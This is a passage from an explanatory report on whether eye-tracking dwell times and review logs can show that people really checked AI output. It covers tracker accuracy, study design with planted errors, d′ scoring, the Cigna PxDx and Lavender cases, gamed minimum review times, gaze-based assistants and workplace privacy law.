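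Accuracy also gets worse during a session as people shift in their chairs, an effect called drift. Latifzadeh and colleagues recalibrated before every block of ten pages. Tsai and colleagues' software tracked the position of each pharmacist's face and prompted anyone who moved too far to move back and recalibrate. Without such steps, a study that always shows the AI's answer first and the evidence second will have its least accurate data on the evidence.

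### Thresholds, sampling and lost data

A 60 Hz tracker records the eye's position every 17 milliseconds, and a 120 Hz tracker every eight. These gaps hardly affect dwell times of several seconds, because the small errors at the start and end of each fixation mostly cancel out. They matter more for saccades, which last around 30 milliseconds during reading, so a 60 Hz tracker takes only about two samples of each and can't measure its speed well.

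The minimum fixation length has a larger effect on dwell time. The shopping study set it at 80 ms, and Latifzadeh and colleagues removed everything shorter than 100 ms. Tang and colleagues describe fixations as lasting more than 200 ms, and the AI-label experiment also used a 200 ms minimum. The median fixation in Latifzadeh and colleagues' data was 187 ms, so a 200 ms minimum would have removed more than half of the fixations they kept.

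A high minimum fixation duration also removes more dwell time from reading with short fixations than from reading with longer ones. Suppose a reader skims one panel with ten fixations of 180 ms each and reads another with ten of 240 ms. With an 80 ms minimum, the panels get 1.8 and 2.4 seconds of dwell time, but with a 200 ms minimum, they get zero and 2.4 seconds. Someone who saw no dwell time on the first panel might conclude that the reader had ignored it.

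Trackers also lose the eye at times, for example when people blink, turn their heads or wear glasses that reflect light. The shopping study flagged any task with less than 70% valid data. Two people who both look at an answer for ten seconds could have recorded dwell times of 9.5 and 7 seconds without being flagged, if the tracker caught 95% of one person's gaze and 70% of the other's. Dividing by the valid share brings both back to ten, but only if the tracker lost data evenly. If it lost the eye mostly when people looked at the bottom of the screen, the correction will add too little time there and too much everywhere else. When there is a gap in the data, software also can't always tell whether the tracker lost the eye or the person looked away, for example at a phone.

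Lagun and colleagues dropped six of their 30 participants because of calibration problems. If such problems are more common among people with glasses or older people, the remaining sample will differ from the staff an employer wants to know about.

### Which instrument for which claim?

| Instrument | What it can support | What it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page log | The source never appeared on the screen, or appeared for at most a certain time | Anyone looked at it |
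| Mouse log | The person opened, scrolled or clicked something | Which paragraph they read |
| Webcam tracker | The person looked at one large panel more than another, or moved between them | Which line or short sentence they looked at |
| Laboratory tracker at 0.5° | The person looked at a particular paragraph, or a particular line if the spacing is generous | Which line of ordinary web text they looked at, for every look |

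Tsai and colleagues' task suited a webcam because the pharmacists compared two large photographs. To improve the recordings, the researchers checked each pharmacist's lighting in an online meeting, had the pharmacists measure the distance from their face to the screen, and excluded people who needed bifocals. Even with these precautions, the same webcam couldn't have shown whether the council officer looked at the line of the water report containing 21 or the line above it.

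## How should a study be designed so that dwell time says something about scrutiny?

Suppose researchers recruit 60 office workers to check AI summaries against the original reports, on a screen like the council officer's. Each worker sees 100 summaries, 20 of which contain an error the researchers inserted, and marks each one right or wrong while an eye tracker records their gaze. The study could produce good evidence about dwell time or almost none, depending on choices the researchers make before it begins.

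### The claim

The design should depend on the claim the researchers want to make. "People who look longer catch more errors" compares different people, so it could be true simply because conscientious people do both. "A person catches more errors when she looks longer than she usually does" compares each person with herself, which removes stable differences in skill and reading speed. "Making people look longer helps them catch errors" is a causal claim, which would need an experiment that randomly showed the source for 20 seconds with some summaries and 60 seconds with others.

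The hypothetical study tests whether a person catches more errors when she looks longer than she usually does. Its main measure is gaze dwell time on the whole source, because outside a laboratory nobody knows which line matters.

### Planting the errors

Right and wrong summaries should differ only in the error. Sun and colleagues wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each piece of AI advice, with the same length and format, and made the incorrect one by flipping the recommendation. They acknowledge that flipped answers don't cover the variety of real AI mistakes, such as invented facts or partly correct answers. The researchers could therefore write a right and a wrong version of each of the 100 summaries and use four kinds of error: a changed figure, a reversed claim, an invented claim and a missing fact. Each worker would see five errors of each kind.

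The researchers would also divide the summaries into five sets of 20 and give each fifth of the workers the incorrect versions of a different set. Each summary would then contain an error for 12 workers and be correct for the other 48, so they could compare how long people look at the same text with and without its error.

Facts missing from a summary need special care because only the source contains a passage that could reveal the error. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The evidence on people is mixed, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

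Removing a fact completely is also harder than it sounds. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that 44% of attempts to completely remove a single fact from a clinical note failed verification. The paper also audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians and found between 7 and 11 discrepancies with the recorded conversation in every one. If the summaries that a study treats as correct contain mistakes like these, a worker who catches one will be scored as raising a false alarm. At least two people should check each of these summaries against its source before the study starts.

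The errors should vary in how obvious they are, because a study can't show whether looking matters if everybody catches every error or nobody catches any. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A small pilot would show whether the invented study's errors have a similar spread.

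Even well-made planted errors may differ from the errors that occur at work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which describes a test with 100 planted errors in scientific papers, gives this warning and adds that nobody knows how common each kind of real error is. The mix of errors can greatly change the overall catch rate. Suppose workers catch 80% of the errors visible in the summary and 40% of the omissions. In a test with 15 visible errors and five omissions, they would catch 14 of 20, or 70%. If four out of five errors in their real work were omissions, they would catch only 48%. Researchers should therefore report results for each kind of error separately.

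### How many summaries should be wrong?

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a visual search experiment by Wolfe and co-workers in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People could still tell targets from other things about as well, but they wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is probably an overestimate because smaller studies found larger shifts. The experiments also involved searching images rather than checking claims.

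Dwell time is probably also shorter when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which people have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that when targets are rare, people can get into the habit of answering "absent", and answer sooner. Someone who has just accepted 50 good summaries in a row may likewise accept the next one sooner, out of habit.

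A worker in the invented study finds an error in every fifth summary, so she will probably look longer and flag more than she would in an office where one summary in a hundred is wrong. Some of that difference is sensible. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told an AI reviewer how often the drafts it checked were wrong and what checks and missed errors cost. At those costs, checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The AI did check more when the stated rate was higher, but the experiment doesn't directly show how people behave.

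The researchers can't simply use a realistic error rate, because they need enough errors to score. If each summary takes 90 seconds, a worker can check 100 summaries, 20 of them wrong, in two and a half hours. At an error rate of 4%, she would need to check 500 summaries over 12.5 hours to see 20 errors. Showing each person fewer errors makes individual scores very crude. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a study in which 20 physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, so each physician could catch only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them. Although more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, 13 to 15 physicians dealt inadequately with the errors, according to a note on the same study by epocrates, a medical reference service.

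One compromise is to recruit another 30 workers and give them only five wrong summaries out of 100. Five errors each are too few to judge any one worker, but the 150 across the group are enough to show whether dwell times and false alarms fall. Having several people check each summary and taking a majority vote wouldn't solve the problem, because people who see the same low rate of errors tend to make the same mistakes, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026).

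Feedback and practice also affect how readily people flag. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback have the opposite effect, which lasts into later periods when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that these bursts raised both detection and false alarms. A practice round in which half of the summaries are wrong and a message corrects every mistake could therefore make workers flag more for the rest of the session. The practice round should have the same error rate as the study, and workers should get no feedback until the end.

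The workers will also know that some summaries are wrong. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose placing deliberate mistakes in the AI output that people use in their jobs. They point out that unannounced tests are more realistic, while a dedicated test setting is safer. In a laboratory, researchers can at least withhold the error rate and ask each worker afterwards how many summaries she thought were wrong.

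### Screen, tracker and written plan

The layout should stay the same, with a summary of about 60 words on the left and a source of about 200 words on the right, both fully visible without scrolling. The researchers would draw areas of interest around the summary and the source, and smaller ones around the faulty sentence and the passage that contradicts it. In the correct version of a summary, they would mark the corresponding sentence and passage for comparison. For an omission, they would mark only the passage in the source. The small areas are one or two lines high, so the study needs a laboratory tracker and large, widely spaced type.

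Dwell time on the contradicting passage is a secondary measure that separates workers who never found the passage from those who looked at it and still missed the error.

Researchers also need rules for discarding data. Sun and colleagues left out every trial in which the tracker captured valid gaze for less than 80% of the time. This rule is reasonable, but it can discard some of the most careful checks if workers lean towards the screen to compare two figures and the tracker loses their eyes. A rule that discards unusually long dwell times, as in the trial with pharmacists, would be worse. The paper should therefore state how many trials were discarded, separately for errors that people caught and errors they missed.

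Researchers should preregister all of this, which means publishing a dated plan before they collect any data. The plan names the claim, the main measure, the minimum fixation length, the rules for discarding data and the statistical model. Eye trackers produce so many measures that some will seem to predict who catches errors by chance. If researchers test 20 independent measures that are unrelated to catching errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. They can still look at measures other than the main one, as long as they present any findings as ideas for the next study.

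### Scoring the answers

Here are two of the workers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average dwell on the source | 55 s | 35 s |
| Wrong summaries flagged (hits) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Right summaries flagged (false alarms) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 50% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Reviewer A looks longer and catches more errors, but she also flags four times as many good summaries. To find out who is better at telling good summaries from bad ones, the researchers need a measure that combines hits and false alarms. The usual one is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory.

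The theory assumes that every summary makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong summaries cause more suspicion on average than right ones, but some right summaries look odd and some wrong ones look fine. On a graph, the levels of suspicion form two overlapping bell curves, one for right summaries and one, further along the scale, for wrong summaries. The theory also assumes that both curves are equally wide. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is d′. When d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell right summaries from wrong ones.

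The reviewer flags every summary that is more suspicious than a certain level, which is called her criterion. Reviewer A flags 20% of right summaries. The top 20% of a bell curve starts 0.842 standard deviations above its centre, so her criterion is that far above the centre of the right summaries. She also flags 80% of wrong summaries, which puts her criterion 0.842 below their centre. The two centres are therefore 0.842 + 0.842 = 1.68 apart. For reviewer B, the distances are 1.645 (the top 5%) and 0.253 (the top 60%), which add up to 1.90. As a formula:

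d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(20%) is −0.842.

If A raised her criterion until she flagged only 5% of the correct summaries, as B does, she would catch 52% of the wrong ones, given her d′. B catches 60%, so part of A's higher hit rate comes from flagging more readily.

An employer might still prefer A. She catches four more errors than B but raises 12 more false alarms, which is a good trade if a missed error does more harm than three false alarms. But these scores don't support the claim that she examines summaries better because she looks at them longer.

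With only 20 errors each, the scores don't support the opposite claim either, because each d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.7 and the reviewers differ by 0.2. The study is informative only if it combines data from many workers. Perfect scores also need an adjustment, because z(100%) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues used a common rule that replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. A worker who catches all 20 errors then gets a hit rate of 97.5%.

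The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. Together, these rates show that the experts could often tell errors from correct ratings, though the hit rate alone would look poor.

d′ doesn't seem to change reliably when targets become rare, so it should carry over to ordinary work better than the hit rate does. Caruso and colleagues' evidence for this comes from visual search, so the group with only five wrong summaries would be a useful test of whether it also holds for checking summaries.

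A participant can flag a wrong summary without noticing its error. Someone who flags 20% of summaries whatever they contain will flag about four of every 20 wrong ones. Researchers can check whether participants noticed the error by asking them to click on the faulty sentence, or on the missing fact in the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an automatic checker flagged 45 real clinical notes that had a confirmed omission, but it named a fact that matched the omission in only 34 of them, based on a rough comparison of wording.

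### Linking catches to dwell time

To connect dwell time with detection, researchers need a statistical model that uses how long a worker looked at the source to predict whether she caught a given error. The model has to allow for people who read slowly and for summaries that take everyone a long time.

For example, one worker usually looks at the source for 40 seconds. A particular summary takes most people 10 seconds longer than average, so she would be expected to spend 50 seconds on it. If she spends 65, her extra dwell is 15 seconds. The model then predicts the catch from this extra dwell, her usual dwell and the summary's usual dwell:

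z(pᵢⱼ) = β₀ + β₁eᵢⱼ + β₂mᵢ + β₃tⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that worker i catches the error in summary j.
- eᵢⱼ is her extra dwell on that summary's source.
- mᵢ is her usual dwell, and tⱼ is the summary's usual dwell.
- uᵢ allows for her being better or worse than others at catching errors, and vⱼ for the error being easier or harder than others.

The researchers' claim concerns β₁. If β₁ is 0.02 per second, 15 extra seconds add 0.3 to z, which raises an even chance of catching the error to 62%. The coefficient β₂ compares slow workers with fast ones and could well be negative, since experts often read faster and catch more. If the researchers used raw dwell time instead, their estimate would mix these effects. Including tⱼ also guards against a reversed result, which occurs when people look longest at the errors that are hardest to catch.

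Khojah and colleagues used a similar model in their experiment with AI labels on code, but to predict dwell time rather than detection. It had terms for each participant, each segment of code, and the order in which people saw the files. The hypothetical study also needs a term for order, because workers will be more tired at the ninetieth summary than at the tenth.

A model fitted only to the wrong summaries would not show reviewer A's habit of flagging too much. Suppose that workers who look 15 seconds longer flag 62% of wrong summaries rather than 50%, but also flag 16% of right ones rather than 10%. Their d′ is about 1.3 in both cases, so looking longer has only made them more willing to flag. Researchers should therefore model whether the worker flags each of the 100 summaries, and test whether extra dwell time increases flagging more for wrong summaries than for right ones. On the z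 scale, the difference between the two increases per extra second is the change in d′ per extra second.

The model treats every extra second as equally helpful, which is unlikely to be right. In *Counting the Bandages*, each additional check by the AI reviewer found fewer errors than the one before. Using the logarithm of dwell time would allow for diminishing returns, because going from 20 to 40 seconds then counts as much as going from 40 to 80.

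The model also can't rule out reverse causation, in which workers look longer because they have already spotted an error. Discarding all gaze after a worker first reports a suspicion would create the opposite bias, because people who spot an error quickly would get short dwell times. A better check is to repeat the analysis using only the first 45 seconds of each summary, leaving out summaries the worker had already answered by then. If longer dwell in that period still predicts catching the error later, reverse causation is less likely. If the link disappears, the extra looking probably came from confirming errors.

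### Testing the model on new people

A model can fit the 60 workers well and still predict poorly for other people, so the researchers should fit it to 48 workers, predict the answers of the other 12, and repeat this until every worker has been in the group of 12.

Testing a model on some of each worker's answers, rather than on all the answers from some workers, would be easier but misleading. Suppose one worker catches 18 of her 20 errors and happens to have unusually short fixations. A flexible model trained on half of her answers can learn that short fixations like hers go with catching errors, and it will then predict the other half well without having learned anything about how people check. Sun and colleagues warn about this problem, and tested their models on people whose data was not used in training.

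Researchers should also compare the gaze model with one that has no gaze data. Sun and colleagues did this with a questionnaire that took a few minutes and covered age, education, experience with AI and general trust in technology. It predicted correct decisions about as well as gaze did. The AUC was 0.64 with the questionnaire alone, 0.62 with gaze alone and 0.66 with both, though these figures are probably slightly too high because each is the best result from seven types of model.

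The researchers should test the model on summaries it hasn't seen. Otherwise it may only have learned which of the 100 errors are easy to find.

### Measures to put beside dwell time

Other measures can show whether a long look at the source involved any checking, but some of them change how people behave.

| Measure | What it adds | What it disturbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves of gaze between summary and source | Shows that the worker could have compared the two | Nothing further, if the tracker is already running |
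| Opening the source from a button | Shows for certain when nobody consulted it | The extra click puts people off opening it |
| Marking and correcting the error | Separates real catches from lucky flags | Flagging takes more effort, so people may flag less |
| Recall questions about the source | Shows whether the worker took in a particular figure | People start to read for the questions |
| Explaining a decision afterwards | Shows what the worker thought she was checking | People forget, or make up reasons that sound sensible |

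The hypothetical study can count gaze shifts without extra work. It should keep the source visible rather than behind a button, because the aim is to measure how people look at a source that is always available.

Recall questions are the most disruptive. The researchers could save them for the end of the session and ask only about the last few summaries. They could also ask half the workers a question after every tenth summary and ask the other half none, then compare the two groups' dwell times to see how much the questions changed their reading.

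Interviews are most useful for interpreting eye movements. In the AI-label experiment, they helped explain why some programmers looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. But they can't replace the recording, because people don't always notice when they look longer at something.

The researchers should also record what the worker does with the summary. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised that an AI rating was wrong but did not change their own. An office worker who notices an error and forwards the summary anyway has checked it, but the error still reaches the reader.

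### Questions for a published claim

Someone reading that longer dwell time means closer checking can ask:

- Did the researchers know which outputs were wrong, and had anyone verified that the others were right?
- What share of outputs was wrong, and did people know?
- Was the dwell time for the evidence, the AI's output or the whole screen?
- Do the results include false alarms as well as hits?
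- Does the comparison concern different people, or the same person on different occasions?
- Does the analysis allow for some errors being harder than others?
- Could people have looked longer because they had already found the error?
- Did the researchers choose the measure and the discard rules before they saw the data?
- Does the result hold for people and outputs that the model had never seen?

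## Can dwell time show in everyday work whether people checked?

Offices have logs of when an item was opened and approved, or sometimes only a count of approvals per person. They rarely have eye trackers or planted errors. Journalists and lawyers have used these logs and counts to argue that people approved a computer's output without examining it.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software that the American health insurer Cigna uses to compare the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, a doctor employed by the company signs off on the denial. According to the report, these doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

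ProPublica's reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees. One document was a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. ProPublica doesn't explain when timing started and stopped for the 1.2-second average.

The number of denials supports a similar conclusion without any timing data. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the doctor had spent 40 eight-hour days only on these claims, each would have received about 9.5 seconds, which is too short to read a patient's records.

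Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says on its website that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and matches codes without using AI. It also says that nobody is denied care, because the review takes place after treatment. These statements don't address the 1.2-second figure, but Cigna's lawyers did in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). They call the figure inaccurate, without giving another, and argue that it wouldn't support the patients' case anyway. They say that the medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

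The two sides therefore disagree about what a review has to include. A person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, perhaps enough to take in two codes but not a coverage policy. But if all 50 claims in a batch were for the same test and the same unlisted diagnosis, a doctor could read the policy once for all of them, and a full minute spent on the batch would average 1.2 seconds per claim. ProPublica doesn't say how Cigna sorted its batches. A doctor who worked this way would still have learned almost nothing about the individual patients.

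Patients sued, and a judge let part of the case go ahead. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) treats the 1.2 seconds as a reason why doctors allegedly couldn't oversee the software. At this stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so this isn't a finding of fact. The judge also found that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx, so its speed had no bearing on their denials. Cigna (2025) denied the allegation in its formal answer. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the trial date is 30 November 2027.

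The time per claim also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica describes a patient whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. An independent reviewer later judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. But Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would reveal few of its mistakes. An auditor could learn more by having other doctors fully review a random sample of denials. If they found 30 wrong denials among 300, they would estimate the error rate at about 10%, give or take 3.4 percentage points.

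### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In a passage Longreads (2024) reproduces, a source said that officers would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. Fortune (2024) reports that the list included up to 37,000 people at one point and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. It says it could not verify the accounts, which came from unnamed sources. The Conversation quotes the military's reply that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The reply describes the required check but gives no other figure for how long officers spent on each target.

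The 20-second figure is one person's recollection, so it is weaker evidence of speed than Cigna's documents. But the source also said that officers used the time to check that the target was male. That check can catch only one kind of error, and a man whom the system had wrongly marked as a militant would pass it however long the officer looked. If the 90% accuracy figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

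### What a short time rules out

Suppose an AI writes a 240-word answer and an employee approves it. At 240 words a minute, she reads four words a second.

| Time on the screen | Words she could read | Share of the answer | What the time supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | 20 | 8% | She didn't read the whole answer |
| 20 s | 80 | 33% | She didn't read the whole answer |
| 60 s | 240 | 100% | She could have read it once |
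| 5 min | 1,200 | 500% | She could have read and checked it, or gone for coffee |

The conclusion about 20 seconds doesn't depend much on her reading speed, because she would have to read 720 words a minute to finish the answer in that time, more than twice the top of the normal range for silent reading. Reading speed matters more for times near the cut-off. Someone who reads 300 words a minute finishes the answer in 48 seconds, so an employer who flags everyone below 60 seconds will wrongly flag some people who read every word. A fair cut-off has to allow for the fastest plausible reader.

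A short dwell time limits how much checking a person could have done, but a long one is weaker evidence that they checked, because they may have been inattentive for much of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of careless reviewers and 2% of careful ones finish within 20 seconds, while 35% of careless reviewers and 70% of careful ones take more than a minute. Times under 20 seconds are then 20 times as common among careless reviewers, but times over a minute are only twice as common among careful ones. If half of all reviewers are careless, someone who finishes within 20 seconds has a 95% chance of being careless, while someone who takes more than a minute has only a 67% chance of being careful.

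### Quick but careful

A short time rules out reading everything, but some people can check properly without doing so. An expert may know which sentence is likely to be wrong. A lawyer confirming a notice period in a standard contract might need to read only 20 words, which takes five seconds. If such experts raised the share of careful reviewers who finish within 20 seconds from 2% to 10%, a short time would be only four times as common among careless reviewers as among careful ones, and the 95% would fall to 80%.

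Rejecting an answer can also take much less time than accepting it. A reviewer can reject a summary after finding one wrong name, but should be satisfied with every statement before approving it. Auditors should therefore worry more about fast approvals than fast rejections. The Cigna doctors' denials of insurance claims count as approvals here, because the doctors were accepting the software's output.

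Batch approval makes the times logged for individual answers meaningless. A manager might study a list of 50 answers for ten minutes and then press "approve all". One system would log 50 approvals in the same second, another would record 12 seconds for each answer, and a third would record all ten minutes for the first answer. Each log would look the same if the manager had spent the ten minutes on the first answer and ignored the other 49.

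People also check things outside what the log covers. They may print the answer, read it in an email notification before opening it, or compare it with a file in another program. A colleague or an automatic test may already have checked it. Before treating a short time as evidence of rubber-stamping, an auditor would have to ask the reviewer about these possibilities and look for traces such as print records or test results. The auditor can also compare the short times with the same reviewer's usual times on similar items.

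### When time becomes the target

An employer who finds many five-second approvals might disable the Accept button for the first minute. A careful expert who needs 20 seconds per answer and handles 100 answers a day would then spend about 67 minutes a day waiting. Careless people could look at their phones until the button worked. Every recorded time would be at least a minute, so the employer could no longer use the log to identify careless reviewers.

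People could build up dwell time on several answers at once without reading any of them. Someone could open ten answers in separate browser tabs, make a five-minute phone call and then approve them all. A log that runs from opening to approval would record 50 minutes of review. Counting only the tab in front would reduce that to five minutes, but the person could still leave each answer open in turn while doing something else. Idle cut-offs can catch some of this, but not if a device keeps moving the mouse.

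A minimum reading time would probably produce a peak in recorded times just above the minimum. After the British government told emergency departments in England to deal with nearly all patients within four hours, studies found a similar sharp peak in waiting times just before the limit. That peak doesn't prove dishonesty, since staff may simply have worked faster, but it shows that a target can distort the measurements. To find out whether people in the reading-time peak were checking, researchers could plant errors before and after introducing the minimum and compare the catch rates. Experiments with forced pauses don't answer this, because they don't reward anyone for a longer recorded time.

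A minimum time works better when people don't know about it. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI reading assistant, excluded two participants who finished in under ten minutes, when the average was 51 minutes. A threshold that far below the average is unlikely to exclude conscientious people, but anyone who knew about it could have met it by waiting.

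### Assistants that respond to gaze

Danry and colleagues tested whether an AI can use a person's gaze to decide what help to offer. Participants read short Wikipedia passages while wearing glasses with cameras that recorded both the scene and their eyes. Every half second, software sent a language model an image of the scene with a red dot where the reader was looking. The model listed what the reader looked at, and after the passage it used the list to guess what the reader had found difficult. A voice assistant then offered explanations. Each participant also used an assistant that guessed the difficulties from the text alone.

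| Measure (36 people) | With gaze | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of facts from the passage | 96.3% | 88.9% |
| Definitions of terms | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Questions about concepts | 51.9% | 49.1% |
| Words the person spoke to the assistant | 57 | 83 |

Only the differences in recall (p = 0.02) and words spoken (p = 0.047) were statistically significant. With three recall questions per passage, the gain in recall amounts to eight more correct answers out of 108. Most people already got every answer right, so a larger effect would have been hard to see.

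Several participants complained that the assistant treated rereading or skimming as a sign of difficulty. One said the parts he had reread were the ones he understood best, and another was comparing two terms when the assistant assumed he wanted definitions of both. People have to reread when they compare a claim with its source, so an assistant that treats rereading as confusion may interrupt the check with an explanation, which could be wrong. Capturing one image every half second also misses about half of a reader's fixations, so the record of what they compared is incomplete.

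Danry and colleagues studied learning from a text and planted no errors in the passages or the assistant's explanations, so their results don't show whether gaze-based help makes people better or worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The assistant also helped only after people had finished reading, because in pilot tests it had often interrupted at bad moments.

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, used simulated gaze to train software that decides when to highlight a warning. The simulated user supervises four delivery drones on a screen with eight readings for each, such as battery level and whether the rotor works. A model of visual attention predicts where the user will look next. The software is scored at every step as follows:

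score = −(sum of weight × |actual value − value the user believes|) − 500 × (number of highlights)

A working rotor counts as 1, a failed one as 0, and the rotor's weight is 100, so the software loses 100 points for each step in which the user doesn't know that a rotor has failed. Highlighting the rotor for one step deducts 500 points, so it improves the score only if the user would otherwise have stayed unaware for more than five steps. This discourages the software from highlighting everything.

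In this simulation, a user who looks at a reading immediately knows its value. Real operators sometimes look at a reading without taking it in, as the pilots in the wrong autopilot mode showed. Software trained on this assumption would stop highlighting a failed rotor as soon as the operator looked at it, even if she hadn't noticed the failure.

Klößner and colleagues report that the software often highlighted critical events sensibly but sometimes missed one. They describe these results as preliminary, based on inspecting examples, and plan to test the system with users. No human took part, so there is no evidence yet about whether it helps people notice failures. The gaze-based reliance model in *RelEYEance* has detected over-reliance while people were working, but detection alone does not prevent errors.

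### Privacy

Gaze data can reveal more than whether somebody checked an answer. Danry and colleagues cite research that links eye movements to confusion, mental effort and mind wandering. Their glasses also filmed whatever was in front of the wearer, which in an office would include confidential documents and colleagues who hadn't agreed to be filmed. Participants gave written consent, and the researchers stored the data locally without names, but the assistant still had to send the images to language models over the internet.

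In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both review times and gaze data if an employer can link them to a person. The employer needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and may collect only the data that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because employees may be afraid to refuse. Employers usually have to assess the risks before they start systematic monitoring. The regulation gives biometric data extra protection when somebody uses it to identify a person, but gaze recorded only to measure reading may not get this protection. National law can add conditions. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor them.

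The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its examples of emotions include embarrassment and satisfaction but not confusion or inattention, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover an assistant like Danry and colleagues'. The Act also classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the rules vary by state. New York, for example, requires private employers that monitor employees' email, phone or internet use to give new employees written notice.

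Employers can also use records for purposes that employees didn't expect. Cigna's spreadsheet tracked how many cases its doctors handled, and it ended up in a news story that named three of the doctors. Deleting such records quickly would protect employees but make it harder for patients to find out how a company decided their claims.

An employer can reduce this conflict by collecting less. To find approvals made without consulting the source, it needs to record only whether anyone opened the source and roughly how long the item was on the screen. This doesn't require a camera, and the employer could report the results by team unless a particular decision is in dispute.
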